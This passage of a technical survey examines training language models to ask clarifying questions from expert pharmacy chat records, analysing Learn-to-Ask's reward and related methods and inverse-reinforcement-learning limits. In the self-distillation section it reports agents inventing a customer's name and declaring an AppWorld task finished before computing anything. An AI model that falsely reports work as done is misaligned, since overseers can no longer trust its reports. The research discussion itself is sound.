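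The list of required evidence also provides a stop label that doesn't depend on when an expert gave up, but the trained model still had trouble deciding when to stop. In tests on MuSiQue, a model that had only imitated good decisions stopped at 95% of the points where it had all the required evidence and at 13% of the points where some was missing. After the full training, those rates fell to 43% and about 6%.

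Levy and colleagues also asked two people to compare pairs of candidate queries. The two people agreed on the better query in 68% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Each agreed with the training rule about as often as with the other person. Any method that treats the expert's next question as the right answer would face similar disagreement, since another expert might well have chosen a different question.

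The trained model then served as part of a customer-service agent on τ²-Bench, with a simulated customer and no further training. In the retail tasks, its success rate rose from 13% to 34% with one prompt and from 12% to 32% with another. There were only 25 tasks, but with each prompt it did better on ten and worse on none.

For open-ended requests, no collection of documents contains what the user wants. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) started with 4,930 detailed requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant and removed information from them. For instance, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points" might become "Help me work on this article". The removed facts are then known, and a simulated user reveals one only when asked for it.

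Their method, DialogGRPO, builds a map of possible conversations before training. At each point, a strong language model that can see the hidden facts proposes several questions, and the simulated user answers them. Conversations that have revealed the same facts merge into one point on the map, whatever order the questions came in, which is the same reasoning as in the target set's graph. Each question receives the reward

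$$R = Q_{\text{ahead}} + \alpha \min(|\Delta|, \delta_{\max})$$

where $|\Delta|$ is the number of hidden facts it revealed, $\alpha$ is a weight and $\delta_{\max}$ is a cap. $Q_{\text{ahead}}$ is an average over sampled continuations of the conversation. It measures how well the final answer covers what the user wanted, minus a small penalty for each question. A question that reveals nothing receives the average $Q_{\text{ahead}}$ at that point, minus the penalty for one question. Training compares the questions at the same point, as GRPO does, but all of them are already written, so the simulator doesn't have to run again.

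Before training, the 27-billion-parameter model responded to about 2% of vague requests with a question. After training, it did so for 88% of requests with an unclear purpose and 91% of those with hardly any information left, but for only 5% of complete requests. On the vaguest requests, the coverage of its final answers rose from 0.38 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the best conversations from the same map gave a coverage of 0.63.

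Without $Q_{\text{ahead}}$, coverage on those requests was 0.60, lower than with SFT. Learn-to-Ask's reward resembles this weaker version because it gives no extra credit for a question whose answer would lead to better questions later.

Zhang and colleagues caution that their simulated user is unusually cooperative, so the gains are probably an upper bound. Real users give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate. A simulated customer built from a pharmacy log would also have only the information the real customer gave the pharmacist. Suppose the customer had heartburn, but the pharmacist never asked about it. If the policy asks, the simulator must either avoid the question or make up an answer. If it avoids the question, the policy gets no reward for a good question, just as it would with a target set. If it makes up an answer, the reward depends on a guess.

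### Dividing a known outcome among turns

Hindsight credit assignment sounds similar to a hindsight reward but solves a different problem. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, applied it to a model's own attempts at tasks with a known result. Where ordinary GRPO would credit every action equally, their method, HCAPO, shows the model the successful final state and measures how probable each of its earlier actions now looks. It then divides this probability by the average for the attempt:

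$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)}{\bar{\pi}_{\text{hind}}}$$

Suppose an attempt has three actions, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Dividing each by their average, 0.6, gives ratios of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Leaving aside a discount for early steps, HCAPO multiplies each ratio by the final reward. A reward of 1 therefore gives credits of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, while a reward of 0 gives all three actions 0. HCAPO adds a normalised version of these credits to GRPO's usual advantage.

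On ALFWorld, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 77.6% with GRPO to 91.4%. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the rate rose from 66.1% to 73.8%. GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken from the same state, had already reached 90.8% and 72.8%, and the gains over GiGPO are well within the variation between training runs.

In the theory behind the ratio, the denominator is the probability of the same action without knowledge of the outcome, so an action gets extra credit only if knowing the outcome makes it look more likely. HCAPO uses the average over the attempt instead, so a routine action that the model would have predicted anyway can get a high ratio even if it contributed little.

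Given a pharmacist's record, HCAPO could divide the final score of 1 among the questions he asked, perhaps giving most of it to the one about heartburn. But it can't assign credit to a question that nobody asked, and it doesn't work without a final score.

### What each method needs

Among these methods, only Learn-to-Ask uses the expert's later turns as a list of things worth finding out.

| Method | Part of the expert record used | Outcome, simulator or environment needed | Main assumption |
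|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-to-Ask | Everything the expert found out later | None beyond choosing successful records | What the expert found out was worth asking about |
| Supervised Reinforcement Learning | The next step | None beyond choosing correct solutions | Similar wording means a similar step |
| PivotRL | The next action | None, but each task needs a checker | An action equivalent to the expert's is a good one |
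| InversePRM | All steps, as examples of expert behaviour | A live environment | What sets the expert apart from the model is what makes the expert better |
| rePIRL | Whole solutions, as examples of expert behaviour | Fresh attempts and, in the main experiments, a check on final answers | The same as for InversePRM |
| Q&D | None | A fixed set of documents and a list of the required evidence | Finding the required evidence sooner makes a question better |
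| DialogGRPO | None, but it needs complete requests | A simulated user, before training | Real users would answer as the simulated one does |
| HCAPO | None | An environment and a final outcome | Actions that look likely in hindsight contributed to the outcome |

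## What the method assumes about the expert's intent

Learn-to-Ask rewards a model for seeking whatever information a pharmacist went on to obtain, which makes sense only if the pharmacist was right to seek it. In an appendix, *Grounded in Reality* acknowledges an "implicit but powerful assumption" that the rest of an expert's record "constitutes a near-optimal plan from the current state". The paper describes the method as a simplification of inverse reinforcement learning because the kind of reward is fixed in advance instead of inferred from the expert's behaviour.

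Their assumption combines several claims about the pharmacist, and any of them can be false while the others are true.

### From the pharmacist's questions to the model's aims

The method assumes that the pharmacist was looking for whatever he found. The same appendix treats the target set as the outcome the expert's question "was designed to achieve". But the extractor can also list facts the customer volunteered, as it did with the yellow phlegm.

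The method also assumes that the information was already worth having at the turn being scored. Suppose the customer mentions in her third message that she keeps pigeons, and the pharmacist asks for how many years, since birds can cause a lung disease. The question is good at that point, but its answer also belongs in the target set for the first turn, so a model that opened the chat with "How many years have you kept pigeons?" could get full marks.

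The method treats whatever the pharmacist left out as unnecessary. Using only successful conversations supports this assumption somewhat, but a conversation can succeed by luck. Suppose a cough medicine is dangerous in combination with a tablet that 5% of customers take, and only 30% of pharmacists ask about that tablet. The other 70% recommend the medicine without asking, and 95% of their customers come to no harm. Even if the researchers removed every conversation that led to harm, the share in which the pharmacist asked would rise only from 30% to 31%.

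A pharmacist can also have the right aim but a poor plan. Suppose a customer's dry cough began soon after she started blood-pressure tablets, some of which cause coughing. The pharmacist asks about fever, phlegm, a sore throat and smoking before he thinks to ask about tablets. At the first turn, each of those four questions receives the same reward as the question about tablets, which led him to the cause.

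An expert can plan well but have the wrong aim. A pharmacist who earns commission might ask whether anyone else at home is coughing because he hopes to sell a larger bottle. He wants the answer, it serves his purpose, and he gets it quickly, but a health service shouldn't train a model to share that purpose. Another pharmacist might ask the same question because he suspects an infection, and the two chats could be identical.

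### Ranking questions by how many experts asked them

Suppose many customers open with the same message about a cough, and every pharmacist asks at least one question. With the experiments' weights, and leaving half credit aside, a model's question earns 4 if it matches the target set and 2 if it doesn't. If a share $f$ of the pharmacists eventually covered a topic, the average reward for asking about it is

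$$4f + 2(1 - f) = 2 + 2f$$

The model's only input is the opening message, which doesn't show which pharmacist's record the trainer will use to score it. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by asking about the topic that the most pharmacists covered. The researchers don't make this calculation, but it follows from their reward.

The topic experts cover most often may not be the most useful one. Suppose 90% of pharmacists cover the duration of the cough and 30% cover heartburn, but the answer about duration changes the recommendation for 2% of customers and the answer about heartburn changes it for 15%. The duration question still earns more on average, 3.8 compared with 2.6, because the formula doesn't include the effect on the recommendation. Giving half credit for every miss would halve the gap without changing the order. The order could change only if the grader gave half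 credit more readily for some topics than for others.

In the researchers' account, an ideal questioner would choose the question with the greatest expected information gain, meaning the one whose answer would most reduce uncertainty about the customer's condition. Nobody can calculate this for an open-ended conversation, so they use experts' choices as a proxy, hypothesizing that years of practice have taught experts to ask informative questions.

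That is plausible, and popular questions are probably more useful on average. But the target set gives the same credit to every question the experts asked later, so it discards the order in which they asked them. If experts tend to ask the most informative question first, that order is evidence of which question was most informative.

The model may still ask a low-ranked question later. Once the customer has said how long the cough has lasted, that topic leaves the target sets and heartburn moves up the ranking. The greater danger comes at the end of the conversation, when the model may stop instead of asking about heartburn.

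### When a rare question competes with stopping

Suppose heartburn is the only topic left. A share $p$ of pharmacists ask about it and the rest stop, so the same context is labeled CONTINUE in some records and STOP in others. Asking earns $2 + \beta$ when the label is CONTINUE and nothing when it is STOP, so its average reward is $p(2 + \beta)$.

In AgentScope's code, which matches the published scores, a correct stop also gets the full question score. AgentJet's tutorial uses the same rule. Under this rule, stopping earns an average of $(1 - p)(2 + \beta)$, so asking has the higher average only if more than half of the pharmacists asked, whatever the value of $\beta$.

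One could also read the published formula as giving a correct stop no question score. Stopping would then earn only $2(1 - p)$, and asking would have the higher average if

$$p > \frac{2}{4 + \beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 2, the threshold would be one third. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, which moves the threshold back to one half. Suppose two of the five messages in a group ask about heartburn and three stop. If the pharmacist asked, each question has an advantage of +1.22. If he stopped, each has an advantage of −1.22, whether a correct stop earns 2 or 4. The average advantage of asking is therefore

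$$1.22p - 1.22(1 - p) = 1.22(2p - 1)$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above one half. Groups with a different mix of questions and stops give a different number in place of 1.22 but the same threshold.

A question that 30% of pharmacists ask has an average reward of 1.2, which is lower than the reward for stopping in both AgentScope's version (2.8) and the other (1.4). Raising $\beta$, the obvious way to encourage questions, doesn't help in these groups because GRPO cancels out the increase.

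These thresholds are derived from the reward, and nobody has measured them in a trained model. They also assume that the group contains only two kinds of message and that the pharmacists who didn't ask about heartburn asked nothing else. If 30% asked about heartburn, another 30% asked about new tablets and 40% stopped, a heartburn question would earn an average of $0.3 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 2 = 1.8$ and a stop would earn 1.6. The heartburn question would then survive, because most pharmacists thought the conversation should continue.

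A trainer who knew the consequences could use a different rule. Let $q$ be the probability that the answer to a question changes the recommendation, $L$ the benefit to the customer when it does, and $k$ the burden of asking. The question is worth asking whenever $qL > k$, regardless of how many pharmacists ask it. A question can be vital because $L$ is very large, even if $q$ is small and most pharmacists have stopped asking it.

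### When the majority is right

Following the majority is sensible if experts make mistakes at random. Much of inverse reinforcement learning relies on a model of this kind, called noisy rationality or Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often but not always. Applied to a pharmacist who has one question left, it gives the probability of asking as

$$p = \frac{e^{\lambda V_{\text{ask}}}}{e^{\lambda V_{\text{ask}}} + e^{\lambda V_{\text{stop}}}}$$

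where $V_{\text{ask}}$ and $V_{\text{stop}}$ are the values of the two options to him, and $\lambda$ measures how reliably he picks the better one. This probability is above one half exactly when asking is worth more than stopping. If pharmacists are noisily rational, then, Learn-to-Ask's threshold is in the right place. The 70% who stopped were right, and the 30% who asked made a mistake.

But suppose the platform pays pharmacists per conversation, and the resulting time pressure makes them all reluctant to ask another question. A 30% chance of asking corresponds to log-odds of about −0.85. If the time pressure lowers the log-odds by 1.5, they would be about +0.65 without it, and about 66% of pharmacists would ask. With this correction, the same log is evidence that the question is worth asking.

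The trainer can't tell from the log which of these explanations is right. Pharmacists may see little value in the question and occasionally ask it by mistake, or they may see its value but usually skip it because they are short of time. To decide, the trainer would need to know something about how pharmacists work.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Even when an expert behaves perfectly, many rewards fit the behaviour, so its purpose remains uncertain. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the expert's behaviour most clearly outperforms the alternatives. That rule selects a single reward, but it doesn't show that the expert was pursuing it.

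Some noise in the expert's behaviour makes the reward easier to infer. A flawless expert always takes the best option, so an observer never learns whether the second-best option was nearly as good or terrible. A noisy expert reveals this by how often they take each one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the formal version. If an expert is noisily rational and the observer models them correctly, the inferred reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. This guarantee fails in all but the most trivial problems if the observer knows only which actions are optimal.

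Watching the same expert in different circumstances can help too. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity for an expert who also values some randomness in their behaviour. Two different discount factors, which set how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones, can do the same. A pharmacy might compare the same pharmacists on busy and quiet days. If many more of them asked about heartburn when nobody was waiting, time pressure would be a likely reason why only 30% usually ask.

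That conclusion still depends on an assumption about how waiting customers affect pharmacists. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer can't avoid such assumptions. They model a person as a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (any rule for turning a reward into behaviour). The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together.

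For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. The pharmacist may want his customers to recover and be fairly good at helping them, or he may want them to stay ill and plan so badly that he keeps recommending the right medicine. Both explanations predict the same chats, so collecting more chats would not help the observer tell them apart.

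The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so the malicious but incompetent pharmacist is about as simple as the kind and competent one. Some absurd explanations are simpler than any sensible one. For example, the pharmacist might want nothing except to do exactly what he does:

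$$R_\pi(s, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the expert takes action } a \text{ in context } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly if the reward is chosen to fit. A realistic account would have to specify each of the expert's biases and its strength, which takes a longer program.

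The proof assumes a reasonable choice of programming language, and only informal arguments support the claim that every sensible explanation is more complicated. People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, which the proof does not rule out. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and what counts as a mistake. An observer has to bring these assumptions to the data. One example is that pharmacists don't want their customers to stay ill.

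### How much damage a small error can do

Perhaps an approximately correct model of the expert would be enough. Skalse and Abate studied this by measuring the distance between the true reward and the inferred one. The distance is 0 if the two rank all policies alike and 1 if they are opposites. Their results are discouraging. If the observer's discount factor differs from the expert's by any amount, however small, no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible. The same is true of any error about how the environment responds to the expert's actions. (The paper describes rewards 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, though by its formula orthogonal rewards would be 0.71 apart.)

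Huge rewards can cancel out. Suppose a reward function gives 990,000 points for reaching some stage of a conversation and takes away 1,000,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty counts as 990,000 when the expert reaches the stage, so the two cancel and don't affect the expert's behaviour. An observer who assumes 0.99 therefore can't rule them out. But if the expert's factor is really 0.991, the penalty counts as 991,000, and the difference of 1,000 points may outweigh everything the expert cares about.

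Small errors in observing behaviour can also be serious, because someone who barely prefers one option behaves almost the same as someone who barely prefers the other. Suppose one pharmacist recommends a syrup over a lozenge 50.1% of the time and another 49.9%. Their preferences are opposite, but telling them apart would take an enormous log of recommendations. Misjudging $\lambda$, the expert's reliability, is harmless, however, because it doesn't change the order in which the inferred reward ranks policies.

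These results concern the worst case, and typical errors could be much smaller. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found both possibilities. They proved that a tiny bias in behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred reward, but the proof relies on a bias that affects precisely the actions in the data, which real biases are unlikely to do. In their example, the expert behaves as the observer expects except in a narrow window around the one recorded action, where certain rewards multiply that action's likelihood by a billion.

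Hong and colleagues also proved a more reassuring result. Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that define the true reward, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, and $D$ the average divergence between the expert's behaviour and the observer's model of it. Under their assumptions,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

so halving the model's error halves the upper limit on the average squared error in the reward. The constant $c$ is larger when the expert's behaviour distinguishes more sharply between rewards. The main assumption is roughly that raising the reward for an option never makes the expert less likely to choose it. This sounds harmless, but the paper gives a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

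Their experiments agreed with the reassuring result. In one, ten people played a spacecraft-landing game, and many crashed because they underestimated gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players and tried to infer the landing pad's position from it. An observer who assumed near-perfect piloting got the position wrong, and the error shrank as the observer's model of the players became more accurate.

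Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is seldom true of real data. They also object that Hong and colleagues' measure of error can mislead. Two rewards that are both near zero are numerically close, but they can still rank every policy in opposite orders. The experiments also had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad. They are therefore poor evidence about inferring everything a pharmacist cares about, but better evidence about a narrow task where someone already knows most of the reward.

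*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports that the kind of mistake an expert makes matters more than its exact size. In its simulations, treating a biased expert as merely noisy led to very poor inferences, while knowing the type of bias but misjudging its strength often gave much better ones. Hong and colleagues note that the same research found a biased expert can reveal more than a perfect one if the observer knows the bias. For example, if a pharmacist is known to hate delays and still stops to ask about heartburn, the question probably matters a good deal. For a pharmacy log, a rough estimate of time pressure could therefore be more useful than thousands of extra chats from equally hurried pharmacists.

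### Fixing the reward in advance

The Learn-to-Ask researchers can reply that they choose one task-specific reward, for covering the information the expert went on to collect, and train on it directly instead of searching through all possible rewards. This reward can't contain million-point bonuses, and it has no discount factor to get wrong. The researchers say this gives up generality in exchange for stability and scale.

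The reply is fair as far as training is concerned. Skalse and Abate also suggest that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is among those that remain. Learn-to-Ask removes the ambiguity by keeping only one kind of reward, so it meets this condition only if covering the expert's list is the right aim, which the researchers assume.

Their reward also resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanation, in which the pharmacist wants only to do what he does. The reward is more flexible, since it accepts his questions in a different order and leaves out items that the extractor considers unimportant. But the model still earns full marks for repeating a mistaken question that gets onto the list, or for stopping too soon when he does. The reward can account for his mistakes only through the extractor, which can leave out questions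 it judges not critical but can't add ones he failed to ask.

For imitation, this may not matter. Skalse and Abate distinguish copying an expert's performance from discovering what the expert wants, and a reward can be useful for copying even if it is wrong about what the expert wants. If a pharmacy only wants a model that questions customers about as well as its current staff do, it doesn't need to know why the staff ask their questions. The researchers, however, hope to train models that surpass human experts, and a model can't learn to correct experts' mistakes from a reward that counts those mistakes as successes. They also leave open how far a policy trained with Learn-to-Ask could fall short of the best one, and suggest that the gap would depend on the quality and coverage of the records.

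Their proposals for going further add judgements from outside the record. In one, a model suggests information that the expert never sought, and a separate reward model, perhaps trained on broader medical knowledge, scores the suggestions. Another is the penalty for ending a conversation without a critical safety question. If 30% of pharmacists ask a safety question and the rest stop, asking earns an average reward of 1.2 and stopping earns 2.8, so a penalty above 1.6 would make asking better on average. But in a GRPO group that contains only these two kinds of message, any penalty below 4 would have no effect. Stopping would still earn more than asking in every record where the pharmacist stopped, and after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages would be the same as without the penalty.

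## Information the policy does not have

Learn-to-Ask's reward can mislead a model even when the pharmacist has the right aims and good judgement. The pharmacist's later questions depended on answers the customer hadn't given at the point where the model must respond, and sometimes on things that never appeared in the chat. Some recorded conversations may also have gone well only by luck.

### Questions that depend on a later answer

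In the cough example, a model that opens with "What colour is your phlegm?" gets the full reward before anyone knows that the customer has phlegm. *Grounded in Reality* concedes that the method can't estimate what would have followed from a question that nobody asked. It proposes building a causal model of the dialogue, which could predict what a customer would have said if asked about headaches instead of fever.

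Averaging over many records largely restores the order. Suppose 100 customers open with nearly the same message. In 80 of the records, the pharmacist asks whether the cough is productive, and in 40 of those he then asks about the colour of the phlegm. Before any half credit, the question about the type of cough averages 0.80 and the question about colour averages 0.40.

Comparing the two questions record by record also favours the right one, which asks about the type of cough. Both questions match a target in 40 records, so GRPO gives neither an advantage over the other there. In another 40, only the question about the type of cough matches, and in the last 20 neither does. The colour question never matches alone, because pharmacists ask it only after asking about the type of cough.

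However, this preserves only the order between a question and its own follow-up. Suppose 30 of the 100 pharmacists ask about heartburn. That would be a reasonable opening question, but it would score 0.30, below the colour question's 0.40. If a GRPO group contained these two questions and none about the type of cough, training would on average favour the colour question.

Averaging also needs enough similar records. In this example, a single record has a 40% chance of distinguishing the type of cough from the colour. Three similar records would all fail 22% of the time ($0.6^3$), and ten would all fail 0.6% of the time. The public dataset averages 80 training conversations per condition, so many opening messages probably have close matches. By the third turn, each customer has given a different series of answers, and close matches are rarer. A neural network also learns from loosely similar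 contexts, but nobody has measured how much this helps here.

When the records don't distinguish the two questions, the model keeps its original preference, and most language models probably already ask about phlegm before asking its colour. The questions can also tie in a large log if nearly every customer who starts the conversation a certain way has phlegm and every pharmacist asks about its colour. That tie does little harm, because the model can also predict that the customer has phlegm.

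Memorisation is more worrying. In AgentScope's example, the only target was ear pain, which nothing in the context suggested. A model that has learned only average patterns will seldom ask about it, but a model that has memorised the record can get the full reward by asking. It may then ask similar new customers about ear pain for no good reason. The models went through the training data four times, so they had some opportunity to memorise it. A large gap between scores on training conversations and new ones would reveal memorisation.

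### Showing a teacher what happened next

Some recent experiments with AI agents varied how much of the future a training method uses. A copy of the model acts as a teacher. It receives the context plus privileged information, such as what happened after the action, and computes the probability of each token of the action given all of this. The actions come from the model's own attempts at a task, not from expert records, so the results are only indirect evidence about Learn-to-Ask.

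Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *What and When to Distill*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a method called SERL. As in GRPO, the final result determines whether training makes an action more or less likely. The teacher mainly adjusts the size of the change, by giving each token of the action a weight of

$$w = \mathrm{clip}\big(\exp(\mathrm{sgn}(A)\,\Delta)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, and $\Delta$ is the token's log-probability with the privileged information minus its log-probability without it. If an attempt went well and the privileged information makes a token more probable, training reinforces that token more strongly. Clipping keeps the weight within fixed limits. A smaller term in the objective also directly trains the model to match the teacher's choice of action.

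The researchers compared several kinds of privileged information by success rate.

| What the teacher receives | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher (plain GRPO) | 75.3% | 64.1% |
| Immediate feedback on the action | 90.0% | 80.1% |
| The next observation | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| The rest of the attempt | 83.1% | 76.6% |
| A successful attempt and immediate feedback | 90.4% | 81.3% |
| A successful attempt, the rest of this attempt and immediate feedback | 76.1% | 77.0% |

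Adding the rest of the attempt to the best combination lowered results by 14 points on ALFWorld and 4 on WebShop. Li and colleagues explain that later events have many causes, so they are poor evidence about any one action. This doesn't explain why the next observation, which comes straight after the action, did worse on ALFWorld than the whole rest of the attempt. Some of the differences may be noise. The success rates in one ALFWorld category mostly move in steps of a twelfth, which suggests that the category has about a dozen games, and one game would then shift the overall average by more than a point. Even the worst combination did no worse than plain GRPO, so seeing too much of the future made the teacher less helpful but not harmful.

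Showing the teacher what happened later did more harm when the model had to imitate the teacher. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to match the teacher's probabilities for every token. In one test, they gave the teacher a complete successful run by another model, which is the closest of these tests to an expert record. They also introduced HINT, in which the model reads its finished attempt and writes a short diagnosis of each turn. The teacher receives the diagnosis for the turn it is scoring, but none of the later actions.

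These are the success rates of a 4-billion-parameter model on WebShop and on two kinds of customer-service task from τ-Bench. The last row is the full version of HINT.

| What the teacher receives | Retail | Airline | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.2% | 12.0% | 21.8% |
| Another model's successful run | 22.5% | 8.5% | 17.4% |
| The final outcome | 28.2% | 13.0% | 33.9% |
| Immediate feedback | 30.4% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
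| The diagnosis | 33.9% | 18.5% | 63.1% |
| The diagnosis and immediate feedback | 34.0% | 19.0% | 64.6% |
| The diagnosis, immediate feedback and outcome | 34.9% | 19.6% | 68.8% |

The diagnosis alone produced about 87% of HINT's full gain. In one attempt, the agent invented a customer's name instead of asking for it, and the system replied that it couldn't find the user. A teacher given only that reply mostly penalized the name, while a teacher given the diagnosis penalized the decision to look up a name. A diagnosis can therefore draw on later events to explain an earlier mistake without giving the teacher later actions to copy.

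Liu and colleagues attribute the harm from the successful run to its later actions. But the teacher received the whole run, including earlier steps that may not have matched the model's own attempt. Cutting the run off at the current turn would have shown which part caused the harm. Some information from later turns also remains after compression. One of the researchers checked 75 diagnoses and judged 17% incorrect, and a recurring fault was citing information that only later turns revealed.

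Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, found a similar failure on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 12.3 before training and 5.3 after learning to match a better-informed teacher. Plain GRPO raised it to 25.6. In one example, the trained agent copied the teacher's quick, confident manner but declared the task finished before computing anything, then submitted a variable that didn't exist. The paper describes the cause as a positive amount of conditional mutual information:

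$$I(Y_k; \sigma \mid X, Y_{<k}) > 0$$

The teacher's next token $Y_k$ depends on the privileged information $\sigma$, even given the task $X$ and everything that came before it. The model never receives $\sigma$, so no amount of training can make its predictions match the teacher's. A pharmacy model with the same fault would act as though the customer had already mentioned her phlegm.

Learn-to-Ask is less exposed to this because it never trains the model to match a better-informed teacher's probabilities. The model proposes its own questions, and a question that the context gives no reason to ask will usually score poorly on average. Su and colleagues also tested two methods that used the teacher only to adjust the reward. These scored 23.8 and 20.2, slightly below GRPO but well above the untrained model. In those methods, however, a test of the finished task determined the basic reward,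 whereas Learn-to-Ask's entire content score comes from the observed future. A trainer could borrow HINT's idea by telling the extractor to omit any item that makes sense to ask about only after another answer, until that answer has been given. The colour of the phlegm, for example, would enter the target set only once the customer had confirmed a productive cough.

### What the expert knew but nobody recorded

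An expert may also act on information that isn't in the record. Suppose the pharmacist's screen shows each customer's earlier purchases, but the chat log doesn't. One customer in ten has bought blood-pressure tablets, some of which cause coughing, and the pharmacist asks only these customers when they started the tablets. Asking this question would match a target in 10% of the records with the same opening message, so the model will probably learn not to ask it.

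The pharmacist never asks customers about other medicines because he can see their purchase history on his screen. The model can't see the screen, so it should ask every customer, but the question is missing from every target set, and a larger log wouldn't add it. The target set lists what the expert still needed to find out, and a model that starts with less information needs to find out more. Giving the model the purchase history would solve the problem, provided that the trainer knew the pharmacists were using it.

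Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate a related problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. In the log, each box is the right one half the time, and the expert always gets the prize. A model trained to predict this log without knowing where the prize is will choose a box at random, then predict with certainty that it contains the prize. It has confused two probabilities:

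$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{box 1 opened}) = 1 \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{open box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

When an expert who knows where the prize is chooses a box, that choice is evidence of the prize's location. A choice made without the expert's knowledge, which the notation marks with "do", is not evidence. Ortega and colleagues use the term "self-delusion" for a policy's mistake of treating its own uninformed choice as if the expert had made it.

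A pharmacy model could draw the same false conclusion from its own questions. In the log, pharmacists ask when a customer started blood-pressure tablets only if the customer takes them. If the model asks a customer who doesn't and gets a vague reply, the chat looks like one with a customer who does, and the model may continue as if this customer takes the tablets. Learn-to-Ask trains only on contexts that pharmacists produced, so it doesn't train the model to treat its own questions as weaker evidence than a pharmacist's.

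*Shaking the foundations* addresses this problem by treating the model's own actions as interventions, which provide no evidence about facts the model didn't know. This requires knowing which hidden facts influenced the expert. The problem also shrinks when the context reveals those facts. For example, if a customer mentions her tablets in her first message, the pharmacist's screen no longer gives him an advantage.

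Agniel, Kohane and Weber reported in 2018 that, in hospital records, the timing of a test order can predict a patient's survival better than the test's result. This may be because doctors order tests at unusual times when a patient looks unwell, and the record includes the time of the order but not always what worried them. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services and found that those with severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. Target sets built from such records would contain more tests for sicker patients. If the notes left out the signs of illness that the doctors saw, a model couldn't tell which patients needed those tests.

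### Learning from the wrong clue

A model can also receive plenty of information but misidentify which part of it influenced the expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical model trained to drive from video that shows a dashboard light. The light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded driver's behaviour very well. But on the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, so nothing prompts it to brake. When the dashboard is hidden, the model has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian ahead, and it drives better.

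The same thing seems to have happened in a realistic driving simulation that the paper cites. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted new expert driving better than one that didn't, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 compared with 0.99. But when the policies drove the car, the one with the extra information covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

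Learn-to-Ask's offline test could miss this kind of failure because every context came from a pharmacist's record. Suppose pharmacists often write "One last question" before their final question. A model could learn to stop after that phrase, and it would score well on new records that also contained it. In a live chat, the model writes the questions itself in a different format, and it might keep asking for too long if the phrase never appeared.

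de Haan and colleagues fix the problem by training a network that can act on any chosen subset of its inputs, then finding out which subset works. To do this, they either ask the expert what to do in selected situations or try the policies in the environment. A stored chat log allows neither. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that each known case has needed its own fix or the expensive remedy of consulting the expert during training, and that nobody has shown any of these to transfer to another case.

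The same confusion can affect rewards. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which researchers learned a reward from people's preferences between attempts. The learned rewards relied on the wrong features even after many comparisons. Learn-to-Ask avoids this risk by comparing questions with an explicit list, but its policy still has to learn which parts of the chat made the listed items worth asking about.

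### Lucky successes

Training only on successful conversations can make a risky choice look as good as a safe one. Suppose 1,000 pharmacy chats reach the same point. In 100 of them, the pharmacist asks about other medicines, and 90 of those customers do well. In the other 900, he stops without asking, and only 90 do well. The successful chats include 90 of each kind, so the two choices look equally good, although asking works nine times as often.

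The example adapts a case from Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*. The method in the title trains a model to predict an expert's action from the context and the final score, then asks it for the action that goes with a high score. The paper finds that copying only the best-scoring records has essentially the same limits. For a simple success or failure, the share of successful records that contain action $a$ in context $s$ is

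$$P(a \mid s, \text{success}) = P(a \mid s)\, \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

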